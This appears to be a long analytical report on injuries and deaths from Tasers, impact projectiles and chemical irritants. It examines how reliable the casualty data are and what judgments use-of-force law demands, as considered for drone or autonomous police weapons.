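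These deaths followed a Taser shock but were not necessarily caused by it. Reuters obtained official cause-of-death rulings in 712 of the first 1,005 cases, and 153 of those named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. Axon's own figure was 24, all from falls or fires rather than the shock itself, according to Gizmodo's *New Report Finds Police Have Used Tasers in a Staggering Number*. The American death toll in 2017 could therefore be put at 1,005, 153 or 24, depending on how deaths were attributed to the Taser.

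An investigation led by the Associated Press used a broader count, covering deaths after police used any force other than guns. Dunklin, Foley and colleagues (2024), in *Why Did More Than 1,000 People Die After Police Subdued Them*, identified 1,036 such deaths between 2012 and 2021. Tasers and facedown restraint were the most common types of force. Adding this total to the Reuters one would count some deaths twice, because many people must be on both lists. The total is also not a Taser count, since officers had held the person face down in 740 of the cases, according to the University of Maryland's *1,000+ People Died After Police Encounters Involving Nonlethal Tactics*.

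Both totals are probably too low. *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024) explains that the team needed official records to confirm each death, and some states keep these secret. The team could document only one death in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, which has 1.6 million people, the same number as in Philadelphia, Mississippi, which has 7,000. Of the deaths the team did document, about 270 were missing from all three of the best-known public databases, and federal mortality data identified police involvement in at most 34%.

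Neither investigation has a denominator, so neither can give a death rate. British data come closer to providing one. Bleetman and colleagues count more than 26,000 firings of Taser probes in the four years to March 2021. Since 2003, they find one death due to the Taser alone, when its spark ignited fuel that a man had poured over himself, and a small number of deaths in which it played a part. But their total averages about 6,500 firings a year, while the same article reports nearly 3,250 in England and Wales for the last of those years. If the true total is closer to half of 26,000, the risk of death per firing is about twice as high as their total implies.

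### The dispute over what killed them

Eric Baker, 52, died in April 2026 after police in Mesa, Arizona, stopped him over a bicycle light. The medical examiner ruled his death a homicide in November (McDowell, 2026, *Medical examiner rules Mesa man's death in police custody a homicide*), and prosecutors brought no charges. The examiner cited blunt force trauma, a fractured skull, broken ribs and Taser injuries (Focal News, 2026, *Medical Examiner Rules Eric Baker's Death a Homicide*). His death belongs in any count of deaths after Taser use, but an autopsy may not be able to show whether the shocks added enough to the beating to count it as a death caused by a Taser.

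This is Axon's main objection to the Reuters total. Longreads quotes the company's spokesman as saying that most of the deaths also involved other police force and that the autopsy rulings were unreliable. His first point is fair. Drugs have also made the cause of death harder to determine from the beginning. Kornblum and Reddy (1991), in *Effects of the Taser in Fatalities Involving Police Confrontation*, examined 16 deaths and attributed 11 to overdoses, three to gunshots and only one to heart disease together with a Taser shock.

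A death certificate that lists a drug overdose or a weak heart does not rule out the Taser as a cause, because a shock could kill someone whose heart would otherwise have coped. *Over half US Taser deaths were vulnerable individuals says report* (Euronews, 2018) notes that more than half of the 1,028 people in the Reuters database belonged to groups that Axon itself calls higher risk, including elderly people, pregnant women, people with heart trouble, and people on drugs or alcohol. Reuters estimated that nearly a third of Americans are at higher risk, and a drone's camera cannot detect heart disease or early pregnancy.

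The autopsy rulings are unreliable, as Axon says, but there is now good evidence of errors in the other direction. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) had independent experts re-examine 87 deaths in custody. They disagreed with the state medical examiner's ruling in 44 cases, and concluded that 36 deaths the medical examiner had called natural, accidental or undetermined were homicides. In these rulings, "homicide" means that another person's intentional actions caused the death. It is not a finding of guilt.

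In 42 of the 87 cases, the original ruling mentioned "excited" or "agitated" delirium, a supposed state of lethal agitation. Major medical groups reject the diagnosis, and critics say it shifts the blame from the police to the person who died. The state's office had called one of those 42 deaths a homicide, while the new reviewers called 25 homicides, according to Forensic Magazine's *Audit*. The audit is more about restraint than Tasers, which come up in only 12 of the 36 reclassified deaths. Still, if other states made the same mistakes, the figure of 153 is more likely too low than too high.

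Axon has also paid for much of the research on whether its weapons are safe. *Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research* (Azadani, Tseng and colleagues, 2011) compared the conclusions of human and animal studies published up to September 2010. Of the studies with an author tied to the company, 96% concluded that the Taser was harmless or unlikely to be harmful, compared with 55% of the rest, according to a summary on HMP Global Learning Network.

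Baliatsas and colleagues saw no such clear difference among their 33 human experiments, 17 of which Axon had at least partly funded. But by their own counts, six of the 17 Axon-funded experiments reported some change in the measurements, compared with nine of the 12 that named another funder. Most of these changes were small and brief, and the experiments measured different things, so this is only a hint of bias. The Axon-funded studies also tended to have fewer participants, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

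### The TASER 10 study and the case for longer shocks

The newest experiment concerns Tasers fired from drones, which the older research hardly covers. A Taser shock usually lasts five seconds, which is enough time for an officer on the spot to move in, but if a drone fires the Taser, the nearest officer may be several streets away. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, give this as a reason for testing shocks of 20 to 30 seconds with the TASER 10, which Axon released in 2023.

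The 14 volunteers, nine men and five women with an average age of 33.8, came from an Axon training course and were accepted first come, first served. Each received $500 and an Axon weapon for taking part. The only automatic exclusion was pregnancy, which volunteers reported themselves, though a doctor also reviewed a medical questionnaire.

The researchers placed two darts by hand in each volunteer's bare skin, on the lower front of the body for seven people and on the lower back for the other seven. They then switched on the current. After 20 seconds, volunteers could press a button to end the shock. If they didn't, it stopped automatically at 30 seconds.

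Seven people lasted the full 30 seconds and one stopped at 28.8. The other six stopped between 20 and 25 seconds, five of them within about a second of the button becoming active. Some of those five would presumably have stopped earlier if they could have. Afterwards the volunteers compared the remaining discomfort to a large mosquito bite.

To assess the effect on the skin, the researchers examined the wounds straight after the shock and 24 hours later, and asked people to report any problems within 48 hours. They found small punctures, slight bleeding, some pale skin around the holes and, the next day, a little crusting. Nobody had an electrical burn or reported a complication.

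The experiment by Kunz and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that 20 to 30 seconds of current carries no higher risk to the skin and underlying tissue than the usual five. No volunteer received a five-second shock for comparison, and the researchers examined the tissue only from outside. Their finding that the current left no visible burns is better supported, at least for these 14 people, but burns are the least worrying of the possible injuries. Placement by hand removed the danger of a dart in the eye, and the study reports no measurements of heart rhythm, breathing or blood chemistry.

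Two of the four researchers, Ho and Dawes, had led 16 of the 17 Axon-funded experiments in the earlier review. The result may still be right, but a buyer should want other researchers to repeat it. Only one of the 33 experiments in that review is known to have gone beyond 15 seconds. It exposed 11 officers to 30 seconds of current from another model and found a mild build-up of lactic acid in their blood. Together with the TASER 10 volunteers, that makes 25 people, none of whom was having a psychotic episode or fighting.

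Longer shocks would also go against what investigators have learned from the deaths. WBBJ's *In hundreds of deadly police encounters, officers broke multiple safety guidelines* reports that most of the violations the Associated Press found involved pinning people face down or shocking them repeatedly. Software could enforce a limit on shocks better than a frightened officer does. But a drone can't physically restrain anyone, and with police still minutes away, even a 30-second shock would rarely last until they arrived. When the shock ended, the drone would have to shock the person again or let them get up.

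## Reading the records of projectiles and tear gas used on crowds

A department can count one person exposed each time an officer fires a Taser, but nobody can make that count for most crowd weapons. A tear gas grenade may reach forty people or four hundred, some of them inside nearby flats, and a stray projectile may bruise someone who never sees a doctor. The records are therefore mostly lists of people known to have been hurt. They are good evidence of what injuries the weapons can cause and which uses cause the worst ones, but a buyer can't use them to work out how often exposure leads to injury.

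### The 2017 review of impact projectiles

Many of the lists come from hospitals. For example, *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to one trauma centre with projectile injuries during 48 hours of protest in 2020. Hospital records don't show how many rounds the police fired, how many hit someone, or how many injured people went home instead of to hospital.

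*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar et al., 2017) is a systematic review of 26 articles, chosen from 3,228 published since 1990. The articles describe 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities, mostly loss of sight. Strikes to the head or neck caused 49.1% of the deaths and 82.6% of the disabilities.

The review's death rate of about 3% (53 of 1,984) is the share of people with recorded injuries who died, not the chance that a shot will kill. Suppose police fire 1,000 foam rounds in a night and hit 300 people, of whom 60 go to hospital and one dies there. The death rate among hospital patients, which is the kind of rate the review gives, is one in 60, or 1.7%. The risk of death is one in 300 for each person hit and one in 1,000 for each round fired.

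The 3% death rate also depends heavily on which articles had been published. Seventeen of the 53 deaths come from a forensic series in which all 17 people had died. Without that series, the rate falls to 1.8%. A hospital in Gaza recorded only one death among 612 patients, and leaving out that series instead raises the rate to 3.8%. The disability rate falls from 15% to 8% without one series of eye-surgery patients, which supplied 154 of the 300 cases. The reviewers did not pool the results statistically, and they warn that their findings can't give a precise estimate of how common these injuries are. The risk of death per shot is almost certainly below 3%, but by an unknown amount.

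The type of round matters too. Rounds containing metal, many of them steel or lead under a thin coat of rubber, caused 237 of the 300 disabilities. In the review's table, 42 of the 53 deaths occurred in Israel and the Palestinian territories, where such rounds were common. The foam and sponge rounds that a police robot would be more likely to carry hardly appear. In one series of 14 people hit by a plastic round whose nose collapses on impact, none died and one had a permanent disability. In another series of 40 people hit by bean-bag rounds, there were one death and three disabilities. These numbers are far too small to show that the newer rounds are safe, and a buyer can't assume that the 3% applies to them either.

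Haar and colleagues conclude that impact projectiles do not appear to be appropriate for crowd control. They argue that the rounds are inaccurate and that a hit in the wrong place does lasting harm, so their conclusion does not depend on a death rate. It would be weaker for use against a single armed attacker, where the alternative may be a firearm.

### The companion review of chemical irritants

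The same five researchers also reviewed tear gas and pepper spray. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) covers 31 studies from 11 countries, with 5,131 injured people. Two died and 58 had permanent disabilities. The death rate among the injured was 0.04%, nearly 70 times lower than for projectiles.

The two rates are not comparable. A single American study of pepper-spray cases reported to a poison-control system supplied 3,671 of the 5,131 people, and none of those 3,671 died or had a permanent disability. They had been exposed to hand-held spray in various settings, so their outcomes are weak evidence of what gas grenades do in a crowd. Excluding them raises the disability rate from 1.1% to 4%.

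The researchers also counted watering eyes and sore throats as minor injuries, although irritants are meant to cause these effects and police injury forms usually seem to omit them. About three-quarters of the 9,261 injuries in the review were minor, and 8.7% were severe.

One of the two people who died was a man in Bahrain who stopped breathing after someone fired tear gas inside his home. The other had a brain injury from a tear gas projectile. Impacts from such projectiles also caused 18 of the 58 permanent disabilities, including four cases of blindness and three amputations. When the container struck someone, 27% of the injuries were severe, compared with 11.6% for gas or powder in the air and 7.2% for sprays. An officer who fires a canister straight at a person is in effect using an impact projectile that has no soft nose.

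The review's most important omission is the crush that can follow when a crowd runs from gas. Haar and colleagues excluded such secondary injuries from their count but mention four disasters: 43 deaths in South Africa in 2001, 15 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 11 in Zimbabwe in 2014, and at least 20 at an Egyptian stadium in 2015. Together these killed at least 89 people, compared with two deaths in the review's total. Someone deciding whether a machine may release tear gas should give these deaths the same weight as those the gas causes directly.

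Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO (2023), two organisations that campaign for tighter control of these weapons, counted more than 119,000 people injured by irritants since 2015 and at least 2,190 injured by projectiles. Medical Xpress (2023) describes this as a partial count, drawn mostly from emergency-room cases. Even totals this large don't show that irritants are 54 times as dangerous as projectiles, because one grenade can expose a whole street, while a single projectile usually hits one person at most.

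The people exposed may also have nothing to do with the protest. *Kids Are Being Harmed by Tear Gas, Pepper Spray Under Trump* (Song, Miller and colleagues, 2026) identified at least 79 children harmed during the recent American immigration crackdown. Most were going about their day when officers used irritants near their homes and schools or fired them into their cars. One infant briefly stopped breathing. A system that checks only whether its intended target is an adult would not detect children downwind.

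### Why Swiss energy limits did not protect eyes

Swiss authorities measured the risk to eyes by energy per unit of area. In *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, Fierz (2024), an ophthalmologist in Zurich, explains why this measure failed. Fierz has compiled 36 known eye injuries from rubber pellets since 1980. Eleven of the first 30 ended in blindness.

The older Swiss launcher fires 35 rubber prisms at once, each weighing about 10 grams. At the minimum permitted range of 20 metres, they spread over roughly four metres by four. Each carries about 10 joules, or 3.9 joules per square centimetre if it lands flat. The authorities put the threshold for penetrating an eye at 6 joules per square centimetre and expected any lasting damage below it to be superficial, such as a scratched cornea.

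But a projectile can blind an eye without penetrating or rupturing it. A blunt blow can bruise the retina, damage the optic nerve or lead to glaucoma years later. In the studies Fierz cites, bruising at the centre of the retina caused lasting visual impairment in 26 to 40% of cases.

The threshold was also too high for the injury it was supposed to prevent. It came from 1960s experiments on the eyes of dead rabbits. Later tests on eyes from human cadavers found a 50% risk of rupture at 3.6 joules per square centimetre, slightly less than a Swiss prism delivers at its supposedly safe distance.

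A lower limit might not be enough, because no single measure works for every object. In one experiment on human eyes, a small metal pellet ruptured the eye at about 1.4 joules, while a baseball took nearly 87. Per square centimetre, though, the pellet took 8.6 joules and the baseball only 1.9. Fierz finds no range of energies known to be safe and doubts that rubber shot could deter protesters without endangering their eyes.

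An automated launcher could always keep to the 20-metre minimum and still blind people, because that distance is not safe. This weakens the argument that software would make weapons safer by obeying the rules every time. Better aim would also help little. When 35 prisms spread over 16 square metres, the shooter chooses roughly where the pattern lands but not who is hit or where on the body.

We can't calculate an injury rate from the 36 cases, which are probably an undercount. Switzerland has no reporting system for these injuries, an attempt to collect data from clinics failed in 2021, and some injured protesters invented cover stories for their employers or insurers. Fierz knows of no Swiss eye injury from a single large projectile, which may mean that single rounds are more accurate or only that police fire fewer of them.

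### *Charting the Crackdown*: 412 cases of misuse

The record from the American protests against immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026 is different because it was built from video. In July 2026, Physicians for Human Rights' *Charting the Crackdown*, a joint project with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, documented 412 incidents in which officers misused crowd weapons in 16 cities between June 2025 and May 2026. More than 90% of the incidents were in the Chicago, Los Angeles, Minneapolis, Newark and Portland areas. Its lead author, Rohini Haar, also led the two 2017 reviews, so it is not an independent check on them.

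The researchers collected videos, photographs and news reports, then matched most scenes to satellite or street-level images to locate them. They confirmed the dates using file data and details in the footage. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, two people coded each incident independently and a supervisor checked it before it entered the dataset.

Physicians for Human Rights' *Misuse of Crowd-Control Weapons in the United States*, a question-and-answer page on the project, lists three ways an incident could qualify as misuse. Officers might have used the weapon on a vulnerable person, such as a child or a pregnant woman; on a journalist, medic or legal observer; or in a prohibited manner, such as shooting at someone's head or releasing gas in an enclosed space. The last category covers 264 of the 412 incidents. The other 148 presumably qualified only because of who the weapon was used on.

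In 119 incidents, or 28.9%, people had visible or self-reported injuries, 203 in all. Nearly half of those injured reported seeking medical care. The 28.9% is not an injury rate for the weapons, because the dataset leaves out every use that followed the rules and every misuse that nobody filmed. The 412 incidents could be most of what happened or a tiny fraction of it. The percentage may be too high because someone with a bleeding face is more likely to end up in a news report than someone who walks away, or too low because video can't show hearing loss or lung damage.

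Cameras probably also affect who appears in the data. Journalists make up 43% of the people subjected to misuse, but Physicians for Human Rights acknowledges that the amount of footage showing this is likely a result of journalists' work. The 43% figure therefore doesn't measure how often police aim at journalists.

More important for automation, the researchers left out incidents in which they would have needed context or legal analysis to decide whether officers should have used force at all. This was sensible because a ten-second clip rarely shows what happened in the minute before. But it means the dataset mostly covers the fourth, fifth and sixth of the eight decisions (the weapon, the aim and the amount), with much less information about whether there was a threat and whether officers could have waited. A developer who trained or tested software on these 412 cases would be using data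 that exclude the hardest judgments.

The report sometimes draws conclusions that this method can't support. Morrissey (2026), in *Immigration officials misused weapons hundreds of times during protests, report finds*, quotes its conclusion that officers failed to meet basic standards of necessity and proportionality in every case. A shot to the head from two metres is misuse on almost any account, but the researchers had set aside the contextual question of whether some force was necessary at that moment.

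#### Which agencies were responsible

The two published figures for the federal share measure different things. The press release from Physicians for Human Rights attributes 86% of incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and other federal agencies, with Los Angeles as an exception. The question-and-answer page gives 64% for DHS agencies alone, across all cities, counting only incidents where the researchers could identify the agency.

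The two figures are roughly compatible. CALÓ News reports that 169 of the incidents occurred in Los Angeles County and that local forces carried out 56% of those. If the 86% applies to the other 243 incidents, about 209 of them were federal. Adding the Los Angeles incidents, at most 44% of which were federal, brings the national federal share to at most about 69%, slightly above the figure for DHS alone, so 86% overstates the national share.

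DHS rejected the findings. Its spokesperson told Morrissey that the real pattern was one of "violent agitators attacking our law enforcement" and that officers take every reasonable precaution. The Los Angeles Police Department told CALÓ News that it "would not characterize any use of force as excessive" based on an outside report alone. The county sheriff's department said its training emphasises de-escalation and that it uses these weapons against specific threats, not peaceful protest. It did not answer when asked why deputies had used weapons contrary to the manufacturer's instructions.

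The DHS reply is about whether officers had reason to use force, which the dataset mostly doesn't test. Even if every protester in the footage had been throwing stones, that would not explain why officers fired at heads.

A separate investigation also indicates that officers injure people at protests and that these injuries are hard to count. Human Rights Watch (2025) documented 65 people injured by officers at the Los Angeles protests between 6 and 14 June 2025, excluding the temporary effects of gas. It attributed 36 cases to city police, 13 to federal agents, eight to sheriff's deputies and one to the highway patrol, and could not identify the agency in seven. More than 280 people contacted a civil-liberties group in the three weeks after the protests began, most of them reporting injuries. The city's police chief said that 52 officers had needed medical treatment and that violence and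 vandalism at times justified "swift and measured action". The 65 cases must overlap with the 169 in *Charting the Crackdown*, so adding the two figures would count some cases twice.

### What makes crowd weapons more dangerous

Neither 2017 review could measure how much any one factor adds to the risk, because few articles recorded the distance, the dose or the delay before treatment. But the same five factors recur in hospital series, forensic reports and video, and most of them have a simple physical explanation.

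Range is the most familiar of these. Eight of the 26 projectile articles either noted that officers had fired from too close or linked distance to the severity of the injury. According to Morrissey, firing from too close was also the most common misuse in the American dataset. Berkeley's Alexa Koenig told CALÓ News that an officer had aimed a weapon at someone's face from a few feet away, though it was meant for use from 10 yards. Firing from farther away is less accurate, and several of the older articles describe rounds that hit bystanders. But range is at least easy to measure, so it is a natural candidate for a hard limit.

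The part of the body hit matters even more. In the projectile review, 261 of 310 eye injuries ended in permanent blindness, while only seven of 738 injuries to the arms and legs caused permanent disability. A series of eye-surgery patients inflates the first figure, but at least two-thirds of the remaining eye injuries still ended in blindness. *College student sues federal government after losing eye during No Kings protest* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports a lawsuit over a projectile that struck a student in Los Angeles in 2026. Shooters sometimes aim at vulnerable parts of the body on purpose. Human Rights Watch describes an officer who told a man, "I'm going to pop you, as you are taking up my focus," and then shot him in the groin. Software that could not fire at that distance would have prevented this shot, but it would help less when a person ducks after the launcher has fired at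 their legs.

The harm from tear gas depends on its concentration and on how long people breathe it, and an enclosed space increases both. Haar and colleagues cite a Hong Kong detention centre where 184 people were injured, probably because it was crowded and closed. A parked car or a stairwell can be just as bad. Outdoors, heat and humidity can make skin irritation worse. Wind can also carry the gas from an open street into homes, through open windows that a drone's camera may not show.

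People can also be trapped in the open. In Los Angeles, Human Rights Watch saw lines of officers push protesters towards other officers, who pushed them back. At one Chicago protest, city police and federal officers gave different instructions, and people who could not follow both sets were shot with pepper balls, which are small projectiles filled with irritant. People in a frightened crowd can also be crushed under these conditions. An autonomous system that treats failure to leave as refusal would misclassify a trapped crowd as defiant, and firing more gas would make it even harder for people to leave.

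Finally, delays in treatment make injuries worse. Seven of the 26 projectile articles noted this, and gave reasons for the delays, including checkpoints, too few specialist surgeons and patients' fear of arrest. In Los Angeles, a volunteer street medic who spent hours helping people with head wounds and a broken leg needed hospital treatment himself after a foam round left him with a deep, open wound. A buyer should therefore ask who will treat the injured if the nearest officer is in a control room, and whether an ambulance can get through the police line.

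## Listing the judgments that use-of-force rules require

The injury records describe what happens after someone fires, but they mostly leave out whether that person should have fired. Courts and human-rights bodies have answered that question case by case, and their answers show what they expect an officer to notice and weigh. Anyone specifying an autonomous system has to decide whether software can make each of these judgments or a person must.

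### *Graham v. Connor* and the reasonable officer

Most American claims of excessive force during an arrest or stop are judged under *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision (reproduced on FindLaw). In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on, and his friend William Berry drove him to a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, to buy orange juice. Graham saw a long queue and hurried out. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious, followed the car and stopped it. While Connor called for backup, Graham got out, ran round the car twice, sat on the kerb and briefly passed out.

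Officers arrived, handcuffed Graham, ignored Berry's pleas to get him some sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. One of them had decided he was drunk. Graham suffered a broken foot, cut wrists and an injured shoulder. Then Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop, and the officers drove Graham home.

A camera could have recorded everything that made Graham look suspicious. The innocent explanation came from Berry and from a diabetic decal that Graham asked the officers to look for in his wallet. Software that only watched Graham would have had the misleading evidence without the explanation.

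The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the officers had gone too far, and told the lower courts to ask whether the force was "objectively reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures of people. Courts weigh the intrusion on the person against the government's reasons for it, using three main factors: how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to anyone, and whether they were actively resisting arrest or trying to flee. Courts judge the force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and ignore the real officer's motives.

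The Supreme Court wrote in *Graham* that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application", although the three factors may look like something a programmer could score. FLETC's *Part II*, a training text for US federal officers, compares the factors to a checklist, but adds that the list is incomplete and that some factors won't apply in every case.

The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *9.27 Particular Rights Fourth Amendment Unreasonable Seizure of Person Excessive Force*, gives jurors in the western states a longer list. They also consider whether the amount of force matched the need for it, how badly the person was hurt, whether the officer tried to limit the force, and how much time the officer had to choose. Lack of time is often a good excuse for a human officer. Software can compute an answer in milliseconds, but it may still not have had time to collect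 the information the decision required.

### How far back an officer has to look

In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls on the car. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he fired twice into the car, unable to see inside, and Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled for him.

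In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule. Courts must consider all relevant events leading up to the force, with no time limit. Judge Higginbotham had written the appeals court's opinion for Felix because precedent bound him to, but he added that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered more than the moment of threat.

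Earlier events can also help justify an officer's use of force. The justices cited *Plumhoff v. Rickard*, in which police shot a driver whose car had come almost to a standstill. The Court had upheld the shooting, partly because the driver had just led police on a five-minute chase, sometimes at more than 100 miles an hour, and was still trying to get away. Software that judged threats from the last few seconds of video could misread both cases, because a nearly stationary car looks harmless and an officer clinging to a moving car appears to be in mortal danger.

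A longer recording would help only if the relevant history took place on camera. An officer may learn by radio or in conversation about a doctor's note, a relative's warning or the reason for a stop. Somebody also has to judge which past events matter, because, as the Supreme Court noted, some won't be relevant.

The justices did not decide whether it counts against officers that they helped create the danger, as Felix may have done by jumping onto the car. The question matters for armed drones because a man who sees one flying at his face may swing whatever he is holding, and software could then classify the swing as an attack.

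### Two men who disobeyed orders

In July 2005, Officer Brian MacPherson stopped Carl Bryan, aged 21, in Coronado, California, for not wearing a seatbelt. Bryan was already upset about a speeding ticket. He got out in boxer shorts and tennis shoes, shouted gibberish and hit his own thighs. MacPherson fired a Taser at him from 20 to 25 feet away without warning. Bryan fell face first onto the road and broke four teeth, and a doctor had to remove one of the probes with a scalpel.

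In *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found an officer's use of a Taser excessive. The court classed a Taser fired with probes as an "intermediate, significant level of force" and treated immediate threat as the most important *Graham* factor. An officer who says he was afraid needs objective facts to support the fear. Wanting to end a tense situation quickly is not enough to justify force that may cause serious injury.

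Several of the facts that decided the case are easy to measure. MacPherson said Bryan had taken a step towards him. Bryan denied this, and the judges noted that one step would still have left him at least 19 feet away. The probe in the side of Bryan's arm and the position of the blood on the road suggested that he had been facing away. A weapon that would not fire at someone standing still at that distance with empty hands would have done better than MacPherson.

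Other facts would have been much harder for software to establish. Bryan said he never heard the order to stay in the car. He apparently expected MacPherson to come back to the passenger window and had turned that way, while the officer was yards away in the other direction. A loudspeaker system can log that it played an order at a certain volume, but the log doesn't prove that a distressed man heard and understood it.

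The judges also treated resistance as a range rather than dividing it into active and passive. The range runs from a protester who won't stand up to a person assaulting an officer, and they put Bryan near the passive end. They faulted MacPherson for giving no warning and apparently not considering gentler options, although he knew that colleagues were on their way. He later argued that Bryan had seemed mentally ill. The judges considered this a reason to use less force, because the purpose of detaining a mentally ill person is to help them.

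Judge Tallman, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, accused the panel of turning the facts of one encounter into a blanket directive for every officer in the circuit. He thought courts should ask only whether an officer's choice fell within a range of reasonable actions. Whatever the merits of this objection in Bryan's case, it applies more strongly to software, because a firing rule written in advance governs every encounter the system handles.

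Ronald Armstrong's resistance was less ambiguous. Welty explains in *Fourth Circuit Issues a Major Opinion on the Use of Tasers* that Armstrong was mentally ill and had fled a North Carolina hospital's emergency department after his sister took him there. A doctor signed commitment papers that described him as a danger to himself but not to others. Three officers found him at an intersection outside, holding on to a signpost. They tried for about 30 seconds to talk him into letting go, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *Estate of Armstrong v. Vill. of Pinehurst*. Then they pressed a Taser against him in drive-stun mode, which only causes pain. He died after the struggle.

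The Fourth Circuit's *Estate of Armstrong Ex Rel. Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst* (2016) held that this use of the Taser was excessive. Under the court's rule, quoted in the law blog Simple Justice's *4th Circuit Tasers Hurt a Lot* (2016), an officer may use such force only if a reasonable officer would see an immediate danger and the force could reduce it. These are separate judgments, and Armstrong's case fails both. Armstrong was clinging to a post, so he wasn't about to run into traffic. The judges also noted that Taser pain has limited value in making people comply and that experts advise against it for emotionally disturbed people, as the ABA Journal's *4th Circuit rules use of Taser can be unconstitutionally excessive force* reports.

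Software that labelled Armstrong "resisting" would have been correct, and a shock based on that label would still have been unlawful.

### Pepper balls at a student party

About 1,000 people had gathered at an apartment complex in Davis, California, for an annual university celebration. Police wanted to break up the party because of traffic congestion, illegal parking and some under-age drinking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court rules police may be liable for pepper ball injuries* (2012). Officers in riot gear fired pepper balls towards a group that included a student, Timothy Nelson. One hit him in the eye and permanently damaged it, and he eventually lost his football scholarship because of the injury.

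Nelson said he and his friends had been trying to leave but were stuck in a narrow breezeway. He also said they could not hear the orders and officers were blocking the exit, Courthouse News reports. Witnesses heard warnings only after the firing had started, according to Willamette Law Online's *Nelson v. City of Davis* (2012). Justia's *Nelson v. City of Davis* (2012) reports that the appeals court found the force unreasonable and denied the officers immunity.

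Officers facing a crowd have to judge whether the individuals in front of them, not just the crowd, have done anything to justify force. One officer in Davis testified that he had instructions to shoot into the crowd. Officers also have to judge whether people are able to obey orders, which a camera behind the police line might not show.

The judges could apply their earlier rulings to the pepper ball, although the weapon was unfamiliar. They reasoned that it combines an irritant with a blow, and that they had already held both kinds of force unreasonable against people who posed no threat and had committed minor offences at most. In their view, officers should have been able to work this out too.

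The reach of such reasoning is still disputed. A *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling against Officer Eric Gomez. According to the petition, Gomez shot David Saccoccio once in the arm with a foam round in 2020 as Saccoccio was climbing into a private yard during a curfew and ignoring orders to stop. The appeals court applied *Nelson* to one part of Gomez's conduct and an older case to another. A human officer has to anticipate how judges might combine two rulings about different weapons only for the scene in front of him, while a developer would have to do so in advance for every scene the system might encounter.

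### The UN's six principles

UN Human Rights (OHCHR) issued the final text of its *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* in 2020, a year after the advance version. Courts have begun to use the guidance, although it is not a treaty. *Less Lethal Weapons*, a page from ICLA, a South African institute whose staff helped develop the guidance, lists a High Court judgment about a civilian killed by security forces.

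The guidance rests on six principles: legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality, non-discrimination and accountability. Legality requires that domestic law authorise the force and that its purpose be legitimate law enforcement. Lawyers can check the authority before anyone deploys a weapon, but the purpose must be legitimate each time the weapon is used. An officer may lawfully spray a man who is punching someone, but may not spray him a minute later as punishment.

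Precaution requires police to plan operations, before anyone meets the suspect, so that force is less likely and injuries are less severe. This partly addresses a question the U.S. Supreme Court left open in *Barnes*. A department that sends a drone rushing at a confused man has a precaution problem even if its response to his next move is defensible.

Under the UN principles, necessity means that officers may use force only when no less harmful means would achieve the lawful aim. They must use the minimum and stop once the need has passed. American law is less strict. The Ninth Circuit accepted in Bryan's case that police need not choose the least intrusive force possible, though courts consider whether gentler options were available. A system built to the American rule could therefore fire when the UN principles would forbid it.

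Proportionality can forbid force even when nothing else would work. Suppose a woman sits in a government office and refuses to leave, and only pepper spray would make her get up. UN Human Rights bars force likely to cause moderate or severe injury merely to make a passively resisting person obey an order. Officers could instead carry her out or wait. This is probably the easiest UN rule to write into software as a prohibition, but somebody still has to recognise passive resistance. If she pulls her arm away when an officer touches it, American judges would place her slightly further along their range of resistance, while software with only two categories would have to put her in one of them.

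Non-discrimination includes a duty to take extra care with people who are especially vulnerable to a particular weapon. An officer may notice a swollen belly or an oxygen tube, or hear about a heart condition from a relative. Police must also not treat people differently because of characteristics such as race. This is very hard to judge from one incident, since a pattern may appear only after many uses. Complete machine records would help reveal such a pattern, provided that someone examines them before hundreds of people have been hurt.

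Accountability requires reports and investigations after the event, and people who can explain what they did.

The principles also lead to some technical requirements. UN Human Rights expects an impact projectile to land within a 10-centimetre-wide circle around the aim point at its designated range. It generally allows officers to fire such rounds only at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent person, to stop an imminent threat of injury. It considers rounds that release several projectiles at once generally too inaccurate to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality, which counts against the Swiss launcher that fires 35 rubber prisms. Laboratory tests can show whether a weapon is accurate enough, but not whether the person it is aimed at is violent. UN Human Rights puts special limits on remote force for a similar reason.

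### A police model built on reassessment

Court rulings describe the judgments after the event, usually years later. British police have a method for making them at the time, called the National Decision Model. It has five steps, arranged in a circle around the police code of ethics:

1. Gather information.
2. Assess the threat and form a working strategy.
3. Consider powers and policy.
4. Identify options and contingencies.
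5. Act, and review what happened.

The officer then goes round again with whatever has changed.

The officers facing the man with a knife in his sister's kitchen might first plan to get the sister out and keep their distance. Then she tells them he stopped taking his medication last week, and he slides down the wall and sits on the floor. He still has the knife and is just as far away, but the threat looks different. The officers' aim does too, because he now seems to need hospital care more than jail.

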